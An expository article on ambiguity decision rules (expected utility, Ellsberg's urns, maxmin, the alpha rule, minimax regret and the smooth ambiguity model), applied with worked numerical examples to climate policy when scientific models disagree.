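# Ambiguity Decision Models for Policy When Scientific Models Disagree

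## Risk, ambiguity and disagreement between scientific models

Ambiguity decision models are formal rules for choosing a policy when people disagree about the probabilities. Economists developed most of them from the late 1980s onwards, using bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn as the standard test case. They later applied these rules to climate policy, where scientific models give different probabilities for the same event.

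The best-known case is climate sensitivity, the long-run rise in the Earth's average surface temperature from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, plot roughly twenty published probability distributions for it on a single graph. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, point out that a value below 1°C looks very unlikely and that most of the curves have much of their probability between 2 and 4.5°C, which was then the official "likely" range of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Much of the disagreement is in the upper tail, where the curves give very different probabilities for the worst warming. A government deciding how fast to cut emissions therefore needs a way to deal with all twenty distributions.

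A policymaker could look for the best probability curve, as Millner and colleagues expect a scientist to suggest, but it is hard to identify. To produce a curve, researchers typically run a climate model many times with different parameter values and weight each run by how plausible its values are. Some treat all values as equally likely, some ask climate experts, and most of the more recent studies check which runs reproduce the past climate. Heal and Millner explain that even the studies that use the past disagree, because some rely on ancient climates, some on the cooling after large volcanic eruptions and some on twentieth-century instrument records. The climate models also differ in their physics, chemistry and biology, and scientists would need a second Earth that they could expose to extra carbon dioxide to rank them properly.

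The government could also act only where every curve favours the same policy. Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, note that this unanimity rule often gives no answer, since a low-emissions policy may do better than a high-emissions one under some models and worse under others. The government then needs a default, which in climate policy has typically been "wait and see".

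The remaining option is to combine the curves, as economists normally do. To get from a temperature to a policy, they also need a damage function and an integrated assessment model. A damage function is the assumed relation between warming and economic loss. Evidence for it is thin at high temperatures. Berger and Marinacci compare three functions fitted to the same published estimates. At 2°C, the average loss is about 1% of world output or less under all three, but at 5°C it is 7%, 14% or 31%, depending on the function. An integrated assessment model is a computer model that joins the economy, emissions, climate and damages; DICE, FUND and PAGE come up most often. Economists use such models to calculate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments then use this figure in their cost-benefit analyses.

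### Averaging the camps

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility. The decision maker gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. For each policy, she multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the policy with the highest total. When the probabilities are known, as in roulette, economists speak of risk. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases where the probabilities are unknown. He proposed axioms for consistent choice and proved that anyone whose choices obey them acts as though she gave every event one definite probability and then maximised expected utility. Economists call this approach Bayesian.

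When expert camps (groups of experts or scientific models) give different probabilities for the outcomes of a policy, a decision-maker can weight each camp by her own probability that its model is the right one, then average the camps' expected utilities. In an invented example, a government can cut emissions now, which has a utility of 85 whatever happens, or wait, which has a utility of 100 if climate sensitivity is moderate and 0 if it is high. One camp puts the chance of high sensitivity at 5% and the other at 35%, so waiting has an expected utility of 95 on the first camp's figures and 65 on the second's. With equal weights the average is 80, and the government should cut now. If it gives the first camp three times the weight of the second, the average is 87.5 and it should wait. The two options are equally good when the second camp's weight is one third, and above that the government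 should cut now.

The government could have averaged the probabilities first. Equal weights on 5% and 35% give 20%, and a 20% chance of high sensitivity gives waiting an expected utility of 80 again. This always happens. Write *w*ₘ for the weight on camp *m*, *p*ₘ(*s*) for the probability that the camp gives to state of the world *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of policy *a* in that state. Then

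Σₘ *w*ₘ [ Σₛ *p*ₘ(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) ] = Σₛ [ Σₘ *w*ₘ *p*ₘ(*s*) ] *u*(*a*, *s*).

On the left, the decision-maker averages the camps' evaluations of the policy, while on the right she blends their curves into one and uses only the blend. The right side doesn't show whether the 20% came from two camps that disagree sharply or from a century of good data on which everybody agrees. *Model Uncertainty* (2020), a mathematical paper on aggregating such evaluations, similarly points out that, without further conditions, an expected utility calculated from one distribution could equally be the opinion of a single expert or a blend of several experts' opinions.

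Berger and Marinacci give a climate example. Eleven climate models estimate the warming from each trillion tonnes of carbon emitted at between 1.0 and 2.1°C, with a mean of 1.6°C. Berger and Marinacci write that a policymaker who weights the models equally will choose exactly the same emissions as one who faces a single agreed value of 1.6°C. That is a little too strong for their own example, in which damage rises with the square of warming, because the average of the eleven squares is about 4% higher than the square of the average. Equal weighting is exactly equivalent to an agreed distribution with the same spread. Expected utility still has no separate response to the disagreement between models, beyond its response to the spread of the blended distribution.

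Millner and colleagues think it is a mistake to blend the climate models' curves into one, because the spread between the curves is information about how little anyone knows, and blending discards it. Heal and Millner add that the models share features and data, so the curves are not independent estimates, and nobody can say objectively how far they depend on one another. A Bayesian can answer that the weights were always meant to be subjective, and that a careful person will give less weight to near-copies. She can also say that she does distinguish a disputed probability of 20% from a well-tested one, because new data would move the first much further. This difference affects what the government should do today only if it can postpone part of its decision until the data come in. The complaint, as Hill (2018) puts it in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of the field, is that the weight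 of evidence may have some place in the Bayesian's beliefs but plays no part in her choices.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Many people's choices depend on whether they know the probabilities. Ellsberg (1961) gives the classic demonstration in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. You bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one urn, and win $100 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong. Ellsberg reports that most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and the same is true of black.

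If such a person assigns probability *p* to drawing red from Urn I, her first preference requires *p* to be below 0.5. Her second requires the probability of black, 1 − *p*, to be below 0.5, so *p* would also have to be above 0.5, and no number satisfies both conditions. If *p* were 0.4, for example, the bet on red would be worth $40 on average from Urn I and $50 from Urn II, which fits her first choice. But the bet on black from Urn I would be worth $60, so she should prefer it to the $50 bet on black from Urn II. Ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern either. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so on the Bayesian account she should choose the bet with the better chance of $100, however she values money.

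Laying out the four possible pairs of draws, as Hill does for a similar pair of urns, shows which of Savage's axioms gives way.

| Bet | Red from both urns | Red from II, black from I | Black from II, red from I | Black from both urns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Urn II | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Red, Urn I | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Black, Urn II | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Black, Urn I | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |

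Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a choice between two bets should depend only on the columns in which their payoffs differ. The two bets on red differ only in the middle columns, and so do the two bets on black. In those columns, black from Urn I pays the same as red from Urn II, and black from Urn II pays the same as red from Urn I. Someone who prefers red from Urn II to red from Urn I should therefore prefer black from Urn I to black from Urn II, but most people prefer black from Urn II.

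Ellsberg's evidence came from hypothetical questions he asked people under conditions he acknowledged were not experimental. The answers varied. A small minority preferred Urn I for both colours, and some economists stuck to the axioms. But he was impressed that a number of sophisticated people kept their preferences after he showed them the conflict with the axioms, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him. Whether they were right to do so is still disputed. Hill reports that later experiments found the same general dislike of unknown probabilities, but that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two.

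Ellsberg used the word ambiguity for a quality of the information behind a probability, which depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. He wrote that ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of information, particularly where opinion and evidence conflict, and he listed widely differing expectations among individuals as one outward sign of it. His urns are therefore relevant to a climate ministry, because the twenty climate curves are ambiguous by this description, however much data went into them. Savage had seen a similar difficulty when he remarked that people feel surer of some of their probabilities than of others, and he complained that his own theory could not make the notion precise.

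The same example works with experts in place of urns. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a theoretical paper, describes a decision-maker who consults four experts and trusts two of them more than the others. If the trusted pair give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 while the other two say 0.5, the plain average is 0.5, the same as for red from Urn II, yet she feels anxious and becomes ambiguity averse. If the less trusted pair disagree instead, she seeks ambiguity. The model is not based on data, but it suggests that people's response to a disagreement may depend on which experts disagree.

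### Three layers of uncertainty

Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, separate uncertainty within a model, uncertainty across models and uncertainty about whether the models are adequate at all. The eleven climate models show how the layers fit together. Each says that warming equals a fixed number times cumulative emissions, plus a random term for measurement error and minor influences that the model leaves out:

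*T* = *θE* + *ε*.

Here *T* is warming, *E* is emissions in trillions of tonnes of carbon, *θ* is the model's estimate of warming per trillion tonnes, and *ε* is a random term. Because of *ε*, policymakers who knew that *θ* was 1.6 still could not predict exactly how much warming a trillion tonnes would cause. This chance within a model is risk. Ambiguity is doubt about which model is right, and policymakers face it because they do not know whether *θ* is 1.0 or 2.1. Misspecification is the possibility that none of the eleven values is right, for example because warming does not rise in a straight line with emissions.

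The first two layers are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Each of the twenty climate-sensitivity curves is already a weighted average of many runs of a model with different parameter values, because the research team did not know which values were right. The curve therefore includes the team's doubt about which version of the model was correct, and a reader can't distinguish that doubt from chance. How much of the uncertainty counts as ambiguity depends partly on how much of it each team had already averaged into its curve.

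Expected utility treats the first two layers of uncertainty alike. Berger and Marinacci argue that a policymaker need not. She may be fairly comfortable with the randomness of the weather but still dislike staking a policy on an unsettled scientific question. They cite experiments in which both students and working policymakers were more averse to the second layer than to the first.

### Treating an expert camp as a prior

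Decision theorists call a single probability distribution over outcomes a prior. In statistics the word usually means a belief held before seeing the data, but here a prior, such as the distribution put forward by one camp of climate scientists, may rest on a great deal of data. The distributions that the decision-maker takes seriously form her set of priors.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), a theoretical paper about a board of experts advising a decision-maker, makes the link explicit by identifying each expert with the probability distribution she assigns. The board is then a set of priors, so rules written for urns can be applied to scientific disputes. A ministry with twenty curves is formally in the same position as a gambler who can think of twenty possible mixtures of balls for Urn I.

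The step requires the experts to share the same attitude to risk. One camp may recommend deep emission cuts because it expects more warming, and another because it minds a given loss more. Only the first camp's reason is a disagreement about probabilities. Because an expert's advice mixes probabilities with attitudes to loss, the decision-maker has to ask each camp for its probabilities and then apply her own utilities to all of them.

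It also represents each camp only by its curve. The camp's arguments, its past record and the data it shares with its rivals can count only through the weights or the decision about whom to admit. Each camp must also be able to provide a curve. An expert who will say only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 10% and 30% has supplied a set of priors rather than a single one, and she may agree completely with her colleagues about that range.

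## The worst-case rule and the alpha rule

Suppose a ministry is choosing among three climate policies: no abatement (no effort to cut emissions), moderate abatement and strong abatement. Three expert camps have each given it their probabilities, which it has combined with its own utilities. The table uses invented figures to show the expected utility of each policy under each camp's probabilities.

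| Policy | Camp A | Camp B | Camp C | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | 100 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Moderate abatement | 90 | 72 | 36 | 66 |
| Strong abatement | 70 | 62 | 48 | 60 |

Camp A expects little damage from warming and favours no abatement. Camp B narrowly favours moderate abatement, and camp C expects severe damage and favours strong abatement. A ministry that weights the camps equally chooses moderate abatement. It is indifferent between the other two policies, although the figures for no abatement range from 10 to 100 and those for strong abatement only from 48 to 70. An ambiguity-averse ministry would prefer strong abatement to none.

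### The worst-case rule

The simplest way to build in that preference is to judge each policy by its lowest figure. Economists call this maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived it from axioms in a working paper, which became a journal article in 1989. If *P* is the set of priors, the score of policy *a* is

*V*(*a*) = the minimum, over all *p* in *P*, of Σₛ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*),

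and the decision-maker chooses the policy with the highest score. The scores in the table are 10, 36 and 48, so the ministry chooses strong abatement. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem the set also contains every blend of the distributions in it. That makes no difference to the scores, because a blend's expected utility is an average of the camps' figures and cannot be below the lowest of them.

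The rule fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment. Hill uses a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the chance of drawing a given colour from Urn I, the unknown urn. If a win has a utility of 100 and a loss 0, a gambler with this range scores a bet on red from Urn I at 30, using 0.3 as the chance of red. She also scores a bet on black at 30, using 0.7 as the chance of red. Both scores are below the 50 she gives a bet on either colour from Urn II.

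Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that someone chooses in this way if and only if her preferences satisfy certain axioms. Expected-utility preferences also satisfy most of these axioms. For instance, she can compare any two options, and she never prefers an option that is worse in every state. The two axioms that set the rule apart are about mixtures. A half-and-half mixture of two options gives, in each state, a 50% chance of each option's outcome in that state, so its utility there is the average of the two options' utilities.

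Expected utility requires independence, which means that if you prefer *f* to *g*, you must also prefer a mixture of *f* with any third option *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when *h* is constant, with the same utility in every state. They argue that people can picture such a mixture more easily, and so are less likely to reverse their preference. Mixing in a constant option also reduces the uncertainty in *f* and *g* equally. If the gambler mixes either of her Urn I bets half and half with a sure 80, its score becomes 55, so the two bets remain tied.

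Mixing the two bets with each other has a different effect, because each bet hedges the other. A half-and-half mixture of red and black has a utility of 50 whichever ball comes out, so it scores 50, although each bet alone scores 30. The other distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the gambler is indifferent between two options, she finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. Full independence would not let her prefer the hedge. Since she is indifferent between red and black, she would have to stay indifferent after mixing each of them with black. Black mixed with black is still a bet on black, so she would have to value the hedge the same as that bet.

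The set of priors in this theorem comes from a person's choices, as the single probability does in Savage's. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second reading, in which the set consists of the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. The axioms then lead to the rule of minimizing the largest expected loss, which the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for an experimenter who has no prior distribution or doesn't know it. This reading is closer to the position of a ministry with three published forecasts. But the theorem doesn't require the ministry's set to match those forecasts, so the ministry needs a separate argument for using them as its set.

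### The alpha rule

With strong abatement, the ministry gives up 30 points on camp A's figures. Under the alpha rule it counts the highest figure as well as the lowest:

*V*(*a*) = *α* × (lowest expected utility of *a*) + (1 − *α*) × (highest expected utility of *a*).

Alpha lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula reduces to the worst-case rule, and at 0 only the most favourable camp counts. In the table, camp C gives the lowest figure for every policy and camp A the highest, so the scores are 100 − 90*α* for no abatement, 90 − 54*α* for moderate and 70 − 22*α* for strong. The ministry still needs some way of setting alpha, but under this rule it should do nothing if alpha is below about 0.28, abate moderately if alpha is between 0.28 and 0.625, and abate strongly if alpha is higher.

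The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the original version in 1951 for people who have no probabilities. It takes a weighted average of the utilities of an option's worst and best outcomes, whereas the later version uses its lowest and highest expected utilities. The difference is large when there are experts to consult. In the earlier example, a government could cut emissions now, for a sure utility of 85, or wait, for a utility of either 100 or 0. Hurwicz's version gives waiting a score of 100(1 − *α*), so the government should cut if alpha is above 0.15, whatever its experts think. The later version uses the two camps' expected utilities for waiting, 95 and 65, so the government should cut only if alpha is above one third.

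Hill points out that people who follow the alpha rule need not like hedging, so the rule can accommodate those who switch to the unknown urn when there are ten colours. For example, a gambler with an alpha of 0.6 might think the chance of her colour in the unknown two-colour urn lies between 0.3 and 0.7. She scores that urn 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46, so she prefers the known urn, which scores 50. With ten colours, the known urn scores only 10. If she thinks the chance of her colour in the unknown urn could be anything from 0 to 0.4, that urn scores 0 under the worst-case rule but 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 40 = 16 under the alpha rule, so she bets on it.

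Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, gave axioms for the version of the alpha rule that uses a set of priors. They treated it as a special case of a broader model in which alpha can vary between options.

### Whether alpha measures attitude

The set of priors is naturally read as the ambiguity a person perceives, and alpha as how much she dislikes it. Ghirardato and colleagues tried to separate the two using only her choices. They say she unambiguously prefers *f* to *g* if she still prefers it whatever third option she mixes into both, so that no hedge would change her mind. They show that she does so exactly when *f*'s expected utility is at least as high as *g*'s under every probability in a certain set. They take this set to be the ambiguity she perceives and attribute the rest of her behaviour to her attitude towards it.

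Urn I shows how fragile the separation can be. One gambler thinks the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and has an alpha of 1. Another thinks it could be anything from 0 to 1 and has an alpha of 0.7. Both give a bet on either colour a score of 30. In fact, they agree on every possible bet on this urn. If the chance of red lies between ½ − *d* and ½ + *d*, an option with utility *x* on red and *y* on black scores

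(*x* + *y*)/2 − (2*α* − 1) *d* |*x* − *y*|,

so alpha and the width of the range affect choices only through the product (2*α* − 1)*d*, which is 0.2 for both gamblers. Someone who sees only their bets cannot tell the one with the narrower range and the stronger aversion from the other. The method of unambiguous preference would give both of them a range of 0.3 to 0.7 and an alpha of 1. That misdescribes the second gambler, who really does think the urn could hold any mixture.

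Inferring the set of priors from choices causes a similar problem for the worst-case rule, which has no alpha. Hill reports the standard result that, when two people follow this rule and have the same utilities, one is more ambiguity averse than the other exactly when her set of priors contains the other's. A wide set could therefore reflect poor information or a strong dislike of ambiguity. Hill worries about this in public decisions such as climate policy, where experts usually supply the facts and society or its representatives supply the values. A set of priors that mixes the two undermines this division of labour.

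One solution is to record which options a person can firmly rank, as well as which she chooses. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, model a person who ranks one option above another only if it is better in both the worst case and the best. Otherwise she declines to rank them. Her firm rankings identify her set of priors, and her choices when she is forced to choose then identify a unique alpha. She would decline to rank any two of the ministry's three policies, because each step towards stronger abatement raises the lowest figure and reduces the highest.

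Another solution is to define the set independently of the decision maker's attitude to ambiguity. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, do this for a planner who has enough money to make two of three buildings safe from earthquakes. If she spends it all on two buildings, exactly one will collapse. If she spreads it evenly, each building has a one-in-three chance of collapsing, and the average number of collapses is still one. But she doesn't know how strongly the collapses are correlated, so the chance of losing all three buildings could be anything from zero to one third. The set contains every distribution of the total loss that is compatible with each building's chance of collapse. Alpha can then represent her attitude to ambiguity. Blanchet and colleagues find that a planner who follows the alpha rule will favour the even split only if she likes ambiguity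 or likes risk.

A ministry that takes its camps from the published literature is in a similar position. Its alpha describes how it responds to disagreement among those camps, as long as the answer it wanted did not influence which camps it included.

### Minimax regret

Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish Wald's criterion from minimax regret, which Savage suggested. A policy's regret on one camp's figures is how far it falls short of the best policy on those figures. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The ministry's regrets are as follows.

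| Policy | Camp A | Camp B | Camp C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | 0 | 2 | 38 | 38 |
| Moderate abatement | 10 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Strong abatement | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The ministry chooses moderate abatement, as it did with equal weights, but without having to weight the camps. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies the criterion to climate policy.

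The drawback of minimax regret is that the choice can depend on an option that would never be chosen. Suppose an official adds an emergency programme with expected utilities of 20, 30 and 75. It would not win under equal weights, the worst-case rule, minimax regret or the alpha rule with any alpha. But it raises the best figure for camp C from 48 to 75, which raises the largest regret from moderate abatement to 39. The largest regret from strong abatement is still 30, so the ministry switches to strong abatement even though it rejects the new programme. This can't happen under the other rules, because a policy's score depends only on its own row of the table.

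### An early application to global warming

Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, brought rules of this kind to environmental policy, where economists had traditionally used expected utility. They argued that a policymaker with a panel of experts whose beliefs diverge widely may be more accurately described as facing pure uncertainty, in which she has no probabilities to work with. They then relied on a theorem from Arrow and Hurwicz (1972), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, that rational rules for pure uncertainty focus on the extremes of what is possible and not on the midpoint.

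A small example shows why. Suppose there are three states of the world, and the decision-maker has no idea which is more likely. Option *f* has utilities of 100, 0 and 0 in the three states, and option *g* has 0, 100 and 100. Each option has the same utility in the second state as in the third, so she can merge those two states without affecting the choice. Option *f* then has utilities of 100 and 0, and *g* has 0 and 100. She knows nothing about the two remaining states, so she has to be indifferent. An option that yields 100 in one state out of three and 0 in the others is therefore exactly as good as one that yields 100 in two. An option with utilities of 100, 50 and 0 is at least as good as the first kind and no better than the second, so it must be equally good too, which means that only the best and worst values matter.

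The alpha rule is only one rule of this type. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), an essay on the history of the idea, the weights on the best and worst cases could also change with the two values or the gap between them. Hurwicz had a clumsier version of the theorem by the end of 1951, and Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped him tidy it up.

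Woodward and Bishop evaluated global warming policies in this way using DICE, the integrated assessment model built by the economist William Nordhaus. They argued that the extremes should guide policy, whereas analysts typically work from the midpoint. They linked this to two familiar ideas in environmental policy. One is the safe minimum standard, which means keeping a natural resource above the level at which it might be permanently lost, unless the cost is unacceptable. The other is the precautionary principle, roughly the view that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm.

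The weak point is the step from disagreement to pure uncertainty. The theorem applies to someone who has no reason to think any state more likely than another, so it doesn't cover a policymaker who trusts one camp more because of its record or its data. If the "states" are the possibilities that camp A, B or C is right, the merging step also means that a hundred research groups agreeing with camp A would count for no more than one. That is an advantage if the groups' models are near-copies of each other, as climate models partly are. But if the groups had reached their view from separate evidence, the policymaker would be ignoring good reasons to believe them.

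### When one camp decides

The most common complaint about the worst-case rule is that it makes the decision depend on a single camp. The ministry would have chosen strong abatement even if camps A and B had never reported. It would also have done so if strong abatement had scored only 49 with each of them. Strong abatement would then have scored 41 points lower than moderate abatement on camp A's figures and 23 lower on camp B's, but 12 higher on camp C's. If someone improved strong abatement by 20 points on the figures of A and B without changing C's, the ministry would have to rate the new version no better than the old.

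Defenders can reply that the deciding camp need not be the same for every policy. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, describe the rule as focusing on the worst prior for each act. Suppose camp A expected strong abatement to badly damage the economy and gave it 30 instead of 70. The lowest figures would then be 10 for doing nothing (from camp C), 36 for moderate abatement and 30 for strong abatement (from camp A), so the ministry would choose moderate abatement. This is a good reply where camps fear different things, but it doesn't help with the original table, in which camp C gives the lowest figure for every policy.

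The rule also never goes against the camps when they agree. If every camp thinks policy *f* is at least as good as policy *g*, then the lowest figure for *f* cannot be below the lowest for *g*. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, build on this by combining two standards. Choosing *f* over *g* is objectively rational if *f*'s expected utility is at least as high as *g*'s under every prior, and subjectively rational if *f*'s lowest expected utility is at least as high as *g*'s. The ministry would therefore check first whether all the camps agree, and compare worst cases only if they don't. In this example the three camps disagree about each pair of policies, so the worst case still determines every comparison.

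Other critics object that the rule is too cautious. Hill gives the example of a gambler who knows nothing about Urn I and so admits every probability of black from 0 to 1. Her score for a bet on black is 0, so she would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones. Hill replies that the set of priors doesn't have to contain every probability the evidence allows. A Bayesian also goes beyond the evidence when she settles on one number. If the gambler used a range of 0.4 to 0.6, she would much prefer Urn I. But a ministry that narrowed its set this way would leave out the most pessimistic camps, and it would need a reason other than disliking the answer they lead to.

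The alpha rule is only a partial remedy, because it gives camp A some influence on the choice but camp B none. Camp B's figures could be anywhere between those of the other two camps without changing any score, even if most of the profession belonged to camp B. If the ministry wants every camp to count, it has to go back to weighting them.

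## The smooth ambiguity model

Averaging gives every camp some influence but takes no account of how far apart the camps are. The smooth ambiguity model keeps the weights and adds a penalty for disagreement. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, score a policy in two steps. The decision-maker first works out its expected utility separately with each camp's probabilities:

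*U*ₘ(*a*) = Σₛ *p*ₘ(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

She then puts each of these figures through an increasing function *φ* and averages the results:

*V*(*a*) = Σₘ *w*ₘ *φ*(*U*ₘ(*a*)).

The *w*ₘ, her second-order weights, are the same camp weights as in the simple average. She chooses the policy with the highest *V*.

If *φ* is a straight line, the second step is an ordinary weighted average, and she ranks policies as she would under expected utility. If *φ* is concave, so that it flattens as *U* rises, a camp 10 points above the average adds less to the score than a camp 10 points below takes away. Of two policies with the same average, she prefers the one for which the camps' expected utilities are closer together. Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion as a dislike of spreading the expected utilities further apart around the same mean.

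This is enough to produce Ellsberg's choices. Suppose a gambler thinks that Urn I holds either 30 or 70 red balls and that the two are equally likely. A bet on either colour then has an expected utility of 30 or 70. With *φ*(*U*) = −exp(−0.02*U*), she finds either bet as good as a sure utility of about 46, its certainty equivalent *φ*⁻¹(*V*). A bet on Urn II is worth 50, so she prefers Urn II for both colours.

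### Separating beliefs from attitude

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from two kinds of choice. They infer the utility function *u* from choices between lotteries with known probabilities. They infer the weights and a second utility function, *v*, from choices between bets on which prior is right, such as a bet that pays out if camp C's model is true. A further assumption links the two kinds of choice and makes *φ* concave when *v* is more concave than *u*, that is, when the decision-maker is more cautious about betting on which camp is right than about a lottery with known odds.

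Their 2002 working paper of the same title gives the example of a manager whose experts report different probabilities that a venture will succeed. She may guess that one expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. But she has much less information than if she knew she had a 20% chance of winning a lottery, so she wants to be more careful.

The weights therefore represent the decision maker's beliefs, and the curvature of *φ* represents her attitude to ambiguity. An economist can ask what a ministry would do if it became more averse to ambiguity without learning anything, by making *φ* more concave and keeping the weights fixed. The worst-case rule doesn't allow this. A set of priors inferred from the ministry's choices reflects both its beliefs and its attitude, and if the set represents only information, the rule fixes the ministry's attitude at extreme aversion.

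The drawback of this separation is that the ministry has to supply the weights. Millner and colleagues, who use the model for climate policy, admit they are uneasy about this. The theory doesn't determine the weights, and a ministry that cannot say how likely each camp is to be right may have no definite weights. It could treat the weights as ambiguous too, but then it would need weights on sets of weights, and so on without end.

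A decision-maker's second-order weights are also hard to observe, because bets on which climate model is true are hard to settle. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth ambiguity model without such bets, using only preferences between options whose outcomes depend on ordinary events. They study the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities.

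### Between the average and the worst case

The ministry's figures for the three camps were 100, 70 and 10 with no abatement; 90, 72 and 36 with moderate abatement; and 70, 62 and 48 with strong abatement. Suppose the ministry weights the camps equally and uses *φ*(*U*) = −exp(−*kU*), where a higher *k* means more ambiguity aversion. The table gives each policy's certainty equivalent.

| Policy | Average (*k* near 0) | *k* = 0.02 | *k* = 0.05 | *k* = 0.2 | Lowest figure |
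|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | 60 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 15.5 | 10 |
| Moderate abatement | 66 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 41.5 | 36 |
| Strong abatement | 60 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 53.1 | 48 |

The ministry chooses moderate abatement at *k* = 0.02 and strong abatement at *k* = 0.05, switching at about 0.028. When *k* is small, the certainty equivalent is roughly the average minus *k*/2 times the variance of the camps' figures. The variance is 1,400 for no abatement, 504 for moderate and 83 for strong. No abatement and strong abatement have the same average, so even a slight aversion to ambiguity makes the ministry prefer strong abatement to doing nothing. Moderate abatement has an average 6 points higher than strong abatement, so the ministry must be more averse to ambiguity before it prefers strong abatement to moderate.

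As *k* rises, the certainty equivalents fall towards the lowest figures, which are the scores under the worst-case rule, because exp(−*kU*) becomes much larger for the lowest figure than for the others. If the camp with the lowest figure has weight *w*, the weighted average of exp(−*kU*) is at least *w* times that camp's term, so the certainty equivalent cannot exceed the lowest figure by more than ln(1/*w*)/*k*. With a weight of one third, the gap is at most 1.1 points when *k* is 1, and it vanishes as *k* grows. Berger and Marinacci state the limit as the minimum over all models with positive weight. In the limit, a camp that the ministry thinks has a 1% chance of being right therefore has as much influence on the score as one it thinks has a 90% chance, while a camp with no weight has none.

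At *k* = 0.05, the other camps' figures still affect the result. Adding 20 points to strong abatement's scores with camps A and B raises its certainty equivalent from 57.9 to 64.6, whereas the same change made no difference under the worst-case rule. If strong abatement had scored only 49 with both camps, its certainty equivalent would have been 48.7 and the ministry would have stayed with moderate abatement.

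With the exponential form, aversion has a stronger effect as the stakes grow. If every figure were ten times as large and *k* stayed at 0.05, the ministry would choose as it now would at *k* = 0.5, which is close to the worst-case rule. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) studies versions of the smooth model with other forms of *φ*, in which aversion fades at large stakes. It shows that expected utility approximates these versions well for all options, but its theorems give no such approximation for the worst-case rule.

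### Distorted weights

Now suppose the ministry can choose any level of abatement *a*. At the best level, a small change in *a* leaves *V* unchanged, so

Σₘ *w*ₘ *φ*′(*U*ₘ(*a*)) *U*ₘ′(*a*) = 0,

where *U*ₘ′(*a*) is the gain or loss that camp *m* expects from a little more abatement. Dividing by the sum of the *w*ₘ*φ*′(*U*ₘ(*a*)) turns the multipliers into weights that add up to one:

Σₘ *ŵ*ₘ *U*ₘ′(*a*) = 0, with *ŵ*ₘ = *w*ₘ *φ*′(*U*ₘ(*a*)) / Σₙ *w*ₙ *φ*′(*U*ₙ(*a*)).

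An expected-utility maximiser would meet the same condition with the original weights *w*ₘ. An ambiguity-averse ministry therefore acts at the margin as if it held the distorted weights *ŵ*ₘ. Because *φ*′ falls as *U* rises, the distortion shifts weight towards the camps that expect bad results. For the exponential *φ*, *ŵ*ₘ is proportional to *w*ₘ exp(−*kU*ₘ). At *k* = 0.05 the ministry's distorted weights are as follows.

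| Evaluated at | Camp A | Camp B | Camp C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Moderate abatement | 5% | 13% | 81% |
| Strong abatement | 18% | 27% | 55% |

Going from moderate to strong abatement loses 20 points on camp A's figures and 10 on camp B's, and gains 12 on camp C's. The average change is a loss of 6 with equal weights, but a gain of about 7 with the distorted weights at moderate abatement. If intermediate policies are available, the ministry will therefore want to move some way towards strong abatement. As it does so, the camps' figures come closer together and the weights become more equal.

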